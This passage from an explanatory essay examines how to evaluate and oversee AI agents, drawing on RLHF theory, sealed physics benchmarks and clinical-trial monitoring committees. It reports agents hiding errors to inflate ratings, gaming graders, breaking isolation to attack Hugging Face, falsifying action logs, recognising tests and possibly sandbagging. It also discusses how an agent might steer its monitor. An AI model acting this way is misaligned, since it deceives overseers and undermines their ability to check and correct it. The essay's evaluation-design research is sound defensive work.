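A suspicious evaluator creates a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But the evaluator is now 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, so she values stopping at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. An open attempt at the installation is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and she values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, even though it usually fails and serves mainly to show that the agent isn't hiding anything.

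Overjustification occurs when an agent produces a worse result in order to make the evaluator underestimate its work less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A coding agent could do the same by spending its 40 hours writing reports.

They prove that these two failures cover every case of a certain kind. Assume that the same events always produce the same log. Compare the behavior that looks best to the evaluator with the behavior that really is best, where neither is both. The first must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is an identity:

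apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The behavior that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so the overestimate must have grown or the underestimate must have shrunk.

One way to try to correct for this is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator can see and what she believes about the rest. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF chose badly, this correction led to the best choice in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was ready to suppress an error, so no number of ratings could reveal how she would value each case. The correction also requires developers to know the evaluator's beliefs, and they normally don't.

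### Which outcomes the engineer should see

Liang and colleagues recommend showing outcomes to evaluators, while Farquhar and colleagues recommend withholding them. Their experiments conflict less than their recommendations do, because the systems they tested had different powers. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant could lie about a television's resolution but could not change it. The agents in Farquhar and colleagues' MONA experiments could change how their own results were measured, by writing the tests, slanting the summary or blocking the camera.

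Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing hindsight as a treatment for single-step exploits and warning that it can encourage multi-step ones. They would rather rely on forecasts and deal with single-step exploits by helping overseers judge better.

For the login system, the choice depends on who produces the record. Suppose outside security testers spend a month trying to break in, and the agent has no access to their tools or their report. If the engineer waits for that report, she learns things that the agent's closing summary can't distort, and training on her later verdict should work much like hindsight feedback. If the record is instead an error log that the agent's own code writes, waiting a month only gives her a longer log, in which an agent that suppresses its errors will look better, as in the installation example.

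The engineer would then do better to judge the steps by what she expects them to achieve. This doesn't require live inspection. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to take far longer than the run, even as long as a whole research project, provided it doesn't use the actual outcome. So she can wait until hour 40, open a record that stops at hour 5, and rate the tests in it without knowing how the code later scored. The agent sees no reactions during the run, and a good score can't make weak tests look useful.

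The same reasoning separates harmless masks from dangerous ones. Hiding error messages makes a failed installation look like a successful one, so training on the masked verdicts gives the agent a reason to conceal failures. Hiding the model's name doesn't have this effect. The agent's own summary is a harder case, because a passage that flatters the engineer may sit next to one that admits a missing password check. If she never reads the summary, the agent is rewarded for neither the flattery nor the admission. A program or a second person could extract the admitted faults and pass only those to her.

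## What happens when AI agents are tested behind a seal?

In a sealed test, the evaluators freeze the agent's finished work and run it on data the agent could never access, so the agent has no chance to shape the resulting evidence. Physicists recently built such a test for AI agents by combining blind analysis with planted signals, two methods they already use to check their own work.

### One public dataset and many hidden ones

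Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, set AI agents four tasks from experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two are measurements, such as finding the mass of the Higgs boson. The other two are calibrations, which correct for a detector's errors. Each test has four steps:

1. The agent receives instructions, a public dataset in the format of real collision data, and a simulation of the detector under normal settings. It works for up to 7.5 hours and may look up published methods on the web.
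2. It delivers a pipeline, a program that takes in a dataset and returns a result with its uncertainty.
3. The evaluators freeze the pipeline and run it offline on between 10 and 40 hidden datasets, called sealed worlds.
4. A scoring program compares each result with the true value, which the evaluators chose when they built that world.

In the real world, the Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV (a unit of particle mass). An agent could answer correctly from memory on a real dataset, but that answer would be wrong in a sealed world where the mass is 115 GeV. The detector's behavior also varies between worlds, and some worlds may contain no Higgs bosons. The number of background events varies by more than the size of the signal, so a pipeline can't infer the signal from the size of the dataset.

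Unlike a blinded physicist, who still handles the data that contain her hidden result, the agent in HEP-Ex-Bench never handles the sealed worlds. By the time its pipeline runs on them, the agent can no longer change anything.

### Scoring the uncertainty as well as the answer

For each world, the scoring program calculates a penalty:

penalty = ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1)

Here σ is the uncertainty from the agent's analysis and σ_ref is the uncertainty from an expert analysis of the same world. The distance between the agent's answer and the truth, divided by σ, is z. Suppose the true mass is 115.0, the agent's answer is 115.4 and the expert's uncertainty is 0.2 (invented figures):

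| Agent's result | z | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 115.4 ± 0.1 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 115.4 ± 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 115.4 ± 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 115.4 ± 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The answer is the same in every row, but the penalty is lowest when the stated uncertainty matches the actual error. This is a proper scoring rule, like the one for the counterfactual Oracle, so an agent gets the lowest average penalty by stating its uncertainty honestly.

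The program averages the penalties over all the worlds. A small bias looks like bad luck in any one world, so the program adds a penalty for errors that go in the same direction in all of them. It also adds smaller penalties for weaknesses that a reviewer would look for, such as a statistical model that fits the data poorly. The final score is e^(−2 × total penalty), expressed as a percentage of the expert's score. An agent that reports its uncertainties accurately, but whose uncertainties are 1.4 times as large as the expert's, gets about 50%, because the expert could have reached that precision with half the data.

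Using many worlds makes it harder for a bad analysis to succeed by luck. Novák and colleagues simulated seven kinds of bad analysis, including one that always reports 125 GeV. With a single sealed world, a bad analysis beat the expert in up to 35% of trials. This fell to about 3% or less with ten worlds and below 0.5% with twenty.

### Eleven models, 396 sessions

Novák and colleagues tested 11 models. Each model received three versions of the instructions, from brief to detailed, and attempted each version three times, for 99 sessions on each of the four tasks. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) exceeded 10%. More detailed instructions didn't seem to help.

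Results varied widely between attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored from 8% to 89% in three sessions on the Higgs mass with the same instructions, so a company that judged it on a single run could have reached very different conclusions depending on the run.

The agents understated their uncertainty far more often than they overstated it. Their uncertainties were often as small as the expert's, but the true values fell outside them too often. A reader would see an impressively precise measurement and could not tell that the precision was false without the hidden true values. False precision can act as one-shot influence on a reader who values precision, whether or not the agent intends it.

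Only six sessions beat the expert, and in all of them Gemini 4 Argon was calibrating jets (sprays of particles that a detector records together). Its corrections were about as accurate as the expert's, but its stated uncertainties were about half as large. The expert had allowed for possible flaws in the physics simulation, which the sealed worlds didn't vary. The agent therefore scored better partly because it left out a risk that could matter with real data. Sealed tests can miss such risks because they only check for problems that their designers thought to include.

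### Submissions built to fail

Novák and colleagues also built nine flawed submissions to check that bad work would score badly. Most were the expert's own analysis with one thing changed. On the Higgs mass task, they scored as follows:

| Change | Score relative to the expert |
|---|---|
| Overstated every uncertainty threefold | 88% |
| Ignored part of the data | 76% |
| Understated every uncertainty | 34% |
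| Skipped the calibration of electrons and muons | 4% |
| Crashed on more than half of the worlds | 1% |
| Reported a remembered value | Under 1% |
| Reported a constant | Under 1% |

The penalty for overstating uncertainty was much smaller than the formula suggests, probably because, on this task, the program recalculates the measurement from the agent's statistical model instead of using the figures in the agent's report. A separate check then penalises reports that give more precision than the model supports.

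None of these changes scored higher than the honest analysis, but some lowered the score surprisingly little. On the task of calibrating electrons and muons, a submission with fabricated data still scored 69%, more than the best model's average across the four tasks. Under this scoring, an agent that can do the honest analysis has no reason to cheat, but an evaluator can't tell from the total alone whether 69% came from mediocre honest work or from good work with false data. The breakdown of the score can help. When one submission counted a fifth of failed particle identifications as successes, large errors appeared only in the corrections it had manipulated.

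Ten more pipelines were openly hostile, for example trying to read the true values, connect to the internet or use up the computer's memory. Novák and colleagues used them to check the test's isolation and reported no scores for them.

Keeping the worlds sealed will take continued care, because the team offers to score new pipelines on request, and each returned score reveals a little about the hidden data, as on any reused test.

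### When the seal is only an instruction

Several of the same physicists had already built a framework in which agents analyse real collision data, for which nobody knows the true answers. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude agents plan an analysis, write the code and draft the paper, while other AI agents review each stage.

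The framework releases the data in steps. The agents first develop their method without the signal region, the part of the data where the result would show up. They then analyse a random 10% of that region. The process then pauses, and a person receives a summary, a draft and a checklist. She can approve the analysis, request changes or halt it. The agents may analyse the full data only after she approves.

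Until then, the agents have a standing instruction never to access the signal region. The human gate controls when the process moves to its next stage, but Moreno and colleagues describe no lock on the files in the blinding protocol. They list among the framework's limitations that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. An agent could therefore break the blinding accidentally by loading a whole file to make a routine plot.

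Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*. They told an agent to reproduce an earlier study without using its published results, but imposed no technical barrier, so they don't call their test blinded. The agent's four main results matched the published ones to within about 2%. The team fixed the method before comparing the results and changed nothing afterwards, so the match can't come from later tuning. But the agent could have achieved the same match by looking up the answers. A company can avoid this doubt by keeping the hidden data on a computer that the agent can't read.

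Releasing the full data also let Moreno and colleagues' agents revise their work. In one analysis, the agents measured how often Higgs bosons decay into tau leptons, on a scale where the standard theory predicts 1. The first unblinded result was 0.34 ± 1.20. An agent then noticed that the calculation used an arbitrary assumption about one background, even though the agents had already measured that background directly. Replacing the assumption with the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13.

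The new method is better, and the change is small compared with the uncertainty. But the correction moved the result closer to the expected value, and nobody can know whether the agent would have looked for the fault if the first result had been 1.20. HEP-Ex-Bench doesn't allow this kind of correction, because the pipeline is frozen before it runs on the hidden data.

The framework hides data from the agents but shows them their reviewers' reactions. In this live inspection, AI reviewers criticise each draft and the agents revise it until the reviewers approve. This catches real mistakes but also gives the agents information about what satisfies the reviewers. One reviewer never sees the framework's checklists or earlier reviews, which at least keeps the other reviewers' opinions from influencing that part of the review. Each agent starts without memories of earlier work, although written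 drafts and a shared log carry information forward.

### Finding the answer or fooling the grader

Physics agents have little to gain from breaking a seal if nobody rewards them for it. In other tests, agents have looked for the answers or for ways around the scoring. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search old test logs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

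| Test | Kind of cheating | Logs with a success due to cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are low, but they are minimums, and 4.8% could easily change which of two similar models ranks first. A seal that holds prevents solution contamination but not grader gaming, because a flawed scoring rule has the same flaw on hidden data. If the tests for the login system count any refused login as a success, code that refuses everybody will pass, however well the company hides the tests.

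### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

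Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out another way to get the secret strings, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained that way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, although it also describes how their beliefs about the grader led them to continue. METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had the right strings. The agents were also wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the string, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

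The impossible tasks probably contributed a great deal. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to look for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common during an earlier training run, which reinforced them. The agents brought this habit to the new test, so this is an example of the training route to steering.

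Some agents also tried to falsify the evidence about themselves. In METR's sample of about 1,300 transcripts, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR found were small trials. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they always wrote about tricking the automatic scorer, never people. METR relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and may have missed subtler cases.

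Hiding the grading method gave these agents a reason to look for it. HEP-Ex-Bench instead publishes its scoring code and hides only the worlds. An agent that knows the scoring rule still does best by measuring accurately and stating its uncertainty honestly. It could also gain by getting access to the hidden worlds, so they must stay isolated from the agent.

### What if the model knows it is a test?

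A model can recognise a test without breaking into anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning in which a model considers how its work will be graded or rewarded. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and behave differently in ordinary use.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would also score 0%.

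Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised the same problem about GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehavior. The publication Transformer reported that Apollo said the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because the model recognised tests more often. OpenAI later added to its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

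Delayed inspection hides the engineer's reactions from the agent, but it doesn't hide that she will inspect the work. This does little harm if she inspects every run after the freeze, because the agent has no uninspected runs in which to behave differently. But if a company tests a few runs and trusts the rest, an agent that can tell them apart can behave badly only in the runs nobody checks.

Recognising a test matters differently when the test measures ability. Knowing that HEP-Ex-Bench is a test doesn't tell an agent the mass of the Higgs boson in a sealed world, so the agent can't score well just by recognising the test. But it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says that the company would probably not catch the model if it sandbagged covertly. A high score on a sealed test of ability is therefore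 better evidence than a low one. In a test for misbehaviour, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test is unlikely to be pretending.

Companies can try to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, much as LIGO needed planted signals that looked real. OpenAI has tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehavior by simulating the work its staff give to coding agents. This can reduce the differences a model might detect, but the company has to keep checking whether newer models detect other differences.

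### A formula cannot be persuaded

In HEP-Ex-Bench, a program calculates the score, so the agent has no human reader to persuade. A confident summary can't alter the true mass in a sealed world. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether delay or masking makes a person harder to sway.

Moreno and colleagues' framework produces reports for people, and two of its analyses show how such reports could mislead. To an expert reading quickly, the reports usually look like the work of a junior graduate student. In one analysis, the agents wrote a faulty test of how well their model fitted the data, which made every fit look nearly perfect until an agent replaced the test. In another, a draft claimed to rule out several standard simulations "at high significance", but an AI reviewer found that the claim rested on an oversimplified treatment of the uncertainties. Someone who saw only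 the near-perfect fits or the confident claim would have had good reason to be impressed.

Even with a sealed test of the login system, the engineer would still have to read the code and judge whether her colleagues could maintain it. Novák and colleagues likewise present their score as a complement to expert review. They didn't ask physicists to judge the agents' reports, so nobody knows whether physicists would have found the overconfident ones most convincing.

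## How can a protocol blind the judges without leaving a run unwatched?

Delaying an inspection stops an agent from studying its judge, but it also leaves nobody able to step in when a run goes wrong. A protocol can avoid this by assigning monitoring and scoring to different people. A monitor watches the run and can stop it, but takes no part in scoring it. The evaluator sees nothing until the freeze, then scores the run. Clinical trials have divided the work in much the same way for decades.

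### What waiting costs

Some harm has to be caught before hour 40. If the coding agent copies the customer database to a public server at hour 6, strangers have 34 hours to download it before the engineer looks. In the July 2026 incident, agents attacked another company during their test, and no later verdict could have undone the attack.

Ordinary mistakes also do more damage the longer they go unnoticed, because later work builds on them. Suppose that each hour the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake that spoils everything it does afterwards, such as misunderstanding how the old system stores passwords. Over 40 hours, the chance of at least one such mistake is 55%, and an unwatched run wastes about 13 hours on average. If someone checks every four hours and corrects the agent, the average waste falls to about 2 hours. These figures are invented, and a real checker would miss some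 mistakes.

The engineer could do the checking herself, but the agent would then have 40 hours of her reactions to learn from. Medical researchers faced a similar problem in the 1960s. Someone had to look at a trial's results as they came in to keep patients safe, but the people running the trial couldn't be expected to judge those results objectively. In 1967, an advisory group therefore recommended bringing in outsiders, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

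### Who sees the results of a clinical trial?

A data monitoring committee is a group of independent experts who review a trial's results while it is still running. The FDA strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious illness. Members should have no financial stake in the result, and people with well-known strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. The guidance divides the work as follows:

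| Group | Does it see how each treatment is doing? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring committee, with its statisticians | Yes | Recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial |
| Outcome committee | No | Decides whether, for example, a patient really had a heart attack |
| Steering committee | No | Deals with recruitment, dropouts and other practical matters |
| Sponsor, usually the drug's maker | No | Makes the final decision to stop |

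The monitoring committee should not judge individual outcomes, because it has seen which treatment is doing better. The outcome committee judges them without knowing which treatment each patient received, even when the doctors and patients know.

The guidance also limits what the monitoring committee tells everyone else. Its meetings have an open session, where the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment and data quality, and a closed session for comparing the treatments. Afterwards, its report may say only that it recommends "the trial continue as designed". If the committee recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed to decide. It should not redesign the trial after seeing the results.

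The FDA treats results shown by treatment group as unblinded even if the treatments are labeled only A and B, since a reader can see that one group is doing better and may guess which one it is. A company that replaces two models' names with letters but shows their scores has the same problem.

*Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked under pressure. RECOVERY tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. In its first two years, the committee oversaw 14 treatments for adults, and the whole trial included more than 45,000 patients. Doctors knew which drug each patient received, so only the running comparison was secret. Two statisticians on the committee wrote separate programs to analyse the data and compared their results before each meeting.

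Britain's medicines regulator asked the committee several times to suspend recruitment or hand over death rates by treatment. The committee shared some other safety figures but never released the death rates, because its members feared that someone who saw early results might end the test of a drug too soon. This is the committee's own account, and nobody can know what the regulator would have done with the figures. Still, the episode shows that people who press to break a blind can have good reasons for asking.

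### How far ahead must a treatment be?

A committee that looks at the results repeatedly risks stopping because of a chance result, so statisticians set a stricter limit for each look in advance. Zhang's university lecture notes give the basic procedure, which is to calculate a test statistic, *z*, at each look and stop the first time it reaches that look's limit.

O'Brien–Fleming limits start very strict and loosen as data accumulate. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

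Suppose the company compares its coding agent with a rival over 100 tasks, looking at the results after every 20. Each task has a winner, and *z* is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

| Hour | Tasks so far | Limit for *z* | Wins needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 4.56 | Impossible, since 20 wins give only 4.47 |
| 16 | 40 | 3.23 | 31 |
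| 24 | 60 | 2.63 | 41 |
| 32 | 80 | 2.28 | 51 |
| 40 | 100 | 2.04 | 61 |

From hour 16 on, the agent needs 22 more wins than losses, which is a far more exceptional result after 40 tasks (31 wins) than after 100 (61 wins). Without stricter limits, the company could declare a winner at hour 8 on the strength of 15 wins out of 20. The stricter limits add only one win to the final requirement, since a company that looked only once, at hour 40, would still need 60.

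Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* support this. Four uncorrected looks at the data raised the rate of false findings above 11%, while O'Brien–Fleming limits kept it near 5%. With one early look, these limits increased the maximum sample size from 500 to at most 519.

Other methods spread the strictness differently across the looks. Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look, which course material from the University of Athens gives as 2.41 for five looks. The agent could then win at hour 8 with 16 tasks out of 20, but would need 63 out of 100 at hour 40. According to a University of Washington (2023) course, the Haybittle–Peto method originally required 3 at every look before the last and the usual 1.96 at the end. RECOVERY's committee had no fixed rule, but it would not consider stopping early for a benefit smaller than 3 to 3.5 standard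 errors. The committee calculated that, with this threshold, even twenty looks would barely raise the error rate.

Committees usually demand less proof of harm than of benefit. Some harms from a coding agent need no statistical proof, so a monitor who sees customer data leaving the company should stop the run regardless of the score.

### A heart benefit that disappeared

The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when early results get out. It tested whether the obesity drug Contrave was safe for the heart in 8,910 patients at raised risk. *Pharmacologic Treatment of Obesity in adults and its impact on comorbidities* gives the number of patients with cardiovascular events after a quarter and after half of the planned total, and subtraction gives the middle row:

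| Period | Placebo | Contrave |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 59 | 35 |
| Second quarter | 43 | 55 |
| Total at the halfway point | 102 | 90 |

The first quarter of the results seemed to show that the drug protected the heart. According to BioSpace's *Orexigen's Failure to Keep a Lid on it*, the monitoring committee gave them to a small team at Orexigen, one of the drug's developers, under strict rules. In March 2015 Orexigen made them public by using them to support a patent application, and its shares rose 32%.

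According to the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog (2015), the trial's leaders agreed unanimously that the release had "made it impossible to complete the Light trial as originally intended". They halted the trial that May, and the FDA required a new one. In later figures, published in PharmaLive's *Heart Benefit For Orexigen Drug Nearly Vanishes With New Data*, the event rate on the drug was only 5% below the placebo rate, with a plausible range from 26% lower to 23% higher.

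With a stopping limit, readers would have known not to trust the first result. By a rough calculation, the first result had *z* = 2.5, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96 but far below the O'Brien–Fleming limit of about 4 for the first of four looks.

Publishing early results can also change later ones. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* warns that people who know or even guess how a trial is going may treat patients, report harms or assess outcomes differently. Similarly, a developer who hears at hour 20 that the company's agent is ahead might restart that agent's crashed server sooner than the rival's.

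The LIGHT results got out through an exception the rules allowed, so a company should be wary of letting a monitor brief even a few developers, however strict the conditions.

### Six rules from physics

The physics cases suggest how to protect the evaluator's side of the protocol:

| What happened in physics | Rule | For the login system |
|---|---|---|
| A calibration step removed the Dark Energy Survey's disguise | Test that the mask survives processing | Search the files for the model's name after the last program has handled them |
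| OPERA physicists who knew the new cable delays could have worked out the hidden result | Keep the key outside the team | Have someone outside the review keep the list of which model wrote what |
| LIGO's analysts went years without a real signal to practise on | Plant known cases | Add faults to some of the code and count how many the engineer finds |
| Measurements of the speed of light may have stopped when the answer looked right | Fix the unblinding criteria | List in advance the checks she must finish before seeing any names |
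| A Kilo-Degree Survey correction after unblinding happened to improve agreement | Disclose later changes | Publish both marks if she changes one |
| OPERA's second test used the same loose fibre | Use a second method with different errors | Have testers attack the running system, instead of asking another engineer to read the same summary |

A later Dark Energy Survey paper shows how a team can set its criteria for unblinding in advance. To, Krause and colleagues (2020) agreed to unblind only after their program had recovered the right answer from synthetic data, colleagues had approved the tests on simulated surveys, and three internal reviewers had explicitly agreed that the analysis was ready. They promised to publish the first unblinded result and to describe any later analysis in a separate section, but they needed no later analysis. They admitted that the work was not fully blind,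 because earlier papers had already revealed some of the measurements.

Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, supports keeping the key outside the team. He argues that blinding works best when a technical team hides the data and other teams analyse them, and notes that at the Large Hadron Collider the same team usually does both. He is otherwise sceptical of strict blinding, partly because physicists will always run more checks when an unblinded result is surprising. A company should expect to run extra checks too, and should plan how to report them rather than promise to run none.

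Repeating a test is a weak substitute for using a second method. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) lists a false result that had "alarmingly successful replications".

### Two judges for a 40-hour run

For the login system, the protocol needs three people. The monitor watches the run. The engineer scores the finished code. A keyholder outside the review masks the files, plants the faults and keeps the key to both. The protocol as a whole is a proposal, although people have tried many of its parts elsewhere:

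| Stage | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The company writes down the grounds for stopping, how it will score a stopped run and when it will unblind | Common practice in trials and physics |
| Hours 0 to 40 | The monitor watches and sends only set messages, and a log records the agent's actions and his decisions | Trial committees work under similar limits; set messages for a coding agent are a proposal |
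| Hour 40 | The company freezes the code and copies it to a computer the agent can't reach | HEP-Ex-Bench did this with agents' physics programs |
| Masked review | The engineer marks the code without the model's name, its test scores or its summary | Experiments on hiding names gave mixed results |
| Planted faults | The keyholder adds known faults to the copy she reviews | LIGO tested its analysts with planted signals; testing the engineer this way is a proposal |
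| Unblinding | She records her mark, sees the hidden facts and may add a second mark | Physicists report late changes; keeping two marks is a proposal |
| Feedback | The agent and its developers learn only whether the run passed | Theory and leaderboard experiments support saying little; applying this to her verdicts is a proposal |

*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* recommends that trial protocols state who will see interim results and who makes the final decision to stop. The company also has to decide how to score a stopped run. If the monitor stops 10 runs out of 100 and 54 of the others pass, the agent's pass rate is 60% if the stopped runs don't count and 54% if they count as failures. Leaving them out would reward an agent whose worst runs are stopped before the engineer sees them.

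The monitor's messages determine how much the agent can learn during the run. Suppose he can send only "continue" or "stop". A stop ends the run, so whenever the agent acts, it has seen only "continue", which it could have planned for from the start. But then the monitor cannot correct the misunderstanding about passwords without throwing away the run.

A third message, "go back to the last saved version and reread the assignment", would let the monitor correct the agent. The agent could learn from that message what the monitor notices. This is less dangerous than learning about the engineer, because the monitor doesn't give the mark. It helps the agent win the engineer's approval only if she and the monitor share a weakness, so the company should choose people with different habits and keep them from discussing the run.

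Nobody can watch closely for 40 hours, and a tired monitor may miss a critical moment. The FDA notes that a short trial can finish before a committee has time to act, and suggests planned pauses, for example before a higher dose. The company could similarly make the agent wait for approval before it accesses live customer data or connects to an outside server.

Planted faults give a rough estimate of how many real faults the engineer misses. If she finds 7 of 10 planted faults and 14 real ones, she is probably catching about 70% of faults, and the code contains about 20 real ones. But 7 out of 10 is consistent with a catch rate from 35% to 93%, so the real total could be between 15 and 40. The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. The keyholder must add the planted faults only to the review copy, or they could end up on the live website.

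### Can the agent steer the monitor?

The monitor watches the run live, so an agent can adapt to him in ways that it can't adapt to the engineer. Reassuring him doesn't directly raise the agent's score, but it can lead him to continue a run he should stop.

The physics framework by Moreno and colleagues has this weakness because the agents write the summary and seven-item checklist that a person reviews before unblinding. One item is whether the background model has passed its tests. The reviewer can open the underlying files, but someone in a hurry might approve the agents' account without checking the work. One of the agents also keeps the log of decisions and failed attempts. For a coding agent, the company should have a separate system record its actions, especially since some agents in the July incident falsified entries about themselves.

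Fixed alarms are harder to explain away. In Moreno and colleagues' framework, one agent runs programmatic checks for signs of trouble, such as negative event counts. Any sign it finds automatically counts as a blocking fault, and the agent that settles disputes among the reviewers may not downgrade it. The company could likewise pause a run whenever the agent contacts an unapproved server, whatever reason the agent gives. But fixed alarms work only for dangers that someone anticipated.

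Hiding the agent's explanations from the monitor would also make him harder to persuade. He would see which files the agent changed and which servers it contacted, but none of its notes. However, he would understand less of what it did. If the agent deleted 300 files, for example, he might miss an explanation in its notes that they were temporary copies.

Suppose 10 runs out of 1,000 are dangerous. With these invented figures, hiding the notes catches more of them but interrupts many more harmless runs:

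| What the monitor sees | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 |
| Actions and the agent's notes | 5 of 10 | 20 of 990 |

Which is better depends on how much damage a dangerous run does and how disruptive a false alarm is. If a false alarm means only a ten-minute pause, 79 more of them may be worth accepting to stop four more dangerous runs. If each false alarm destroys up to 40 hours of work, the company will soon be tempted to ignore the monitor.

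The FDA's guidance suggests a compromise. Safety teams review harms but should not see whether a drug works, and they usually recommend whether the sponsor should report a danger. The monitoring committee can recommend ending a trial, so it should see the benefits as well as the harms to weigh them against each other. Similarly, a company could let a monitor who sees only an agent's actions pause a run, and have a second person read the agent's notes before deciding whether to end it. The agent could still mislead the second person, but the pause would already have given that person a reason to be suspicious.

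Training could undo these precautions. If developers train the next model only on runs that the monitor allowed to finish, they will reward whatever kept the monitor from stopping a run, including reassuring notes and actions that looked harmless in the log. Keeping the monitor's decisions out of training would prevent this, but the developers would also lose examples of the behavior they most want to train away.
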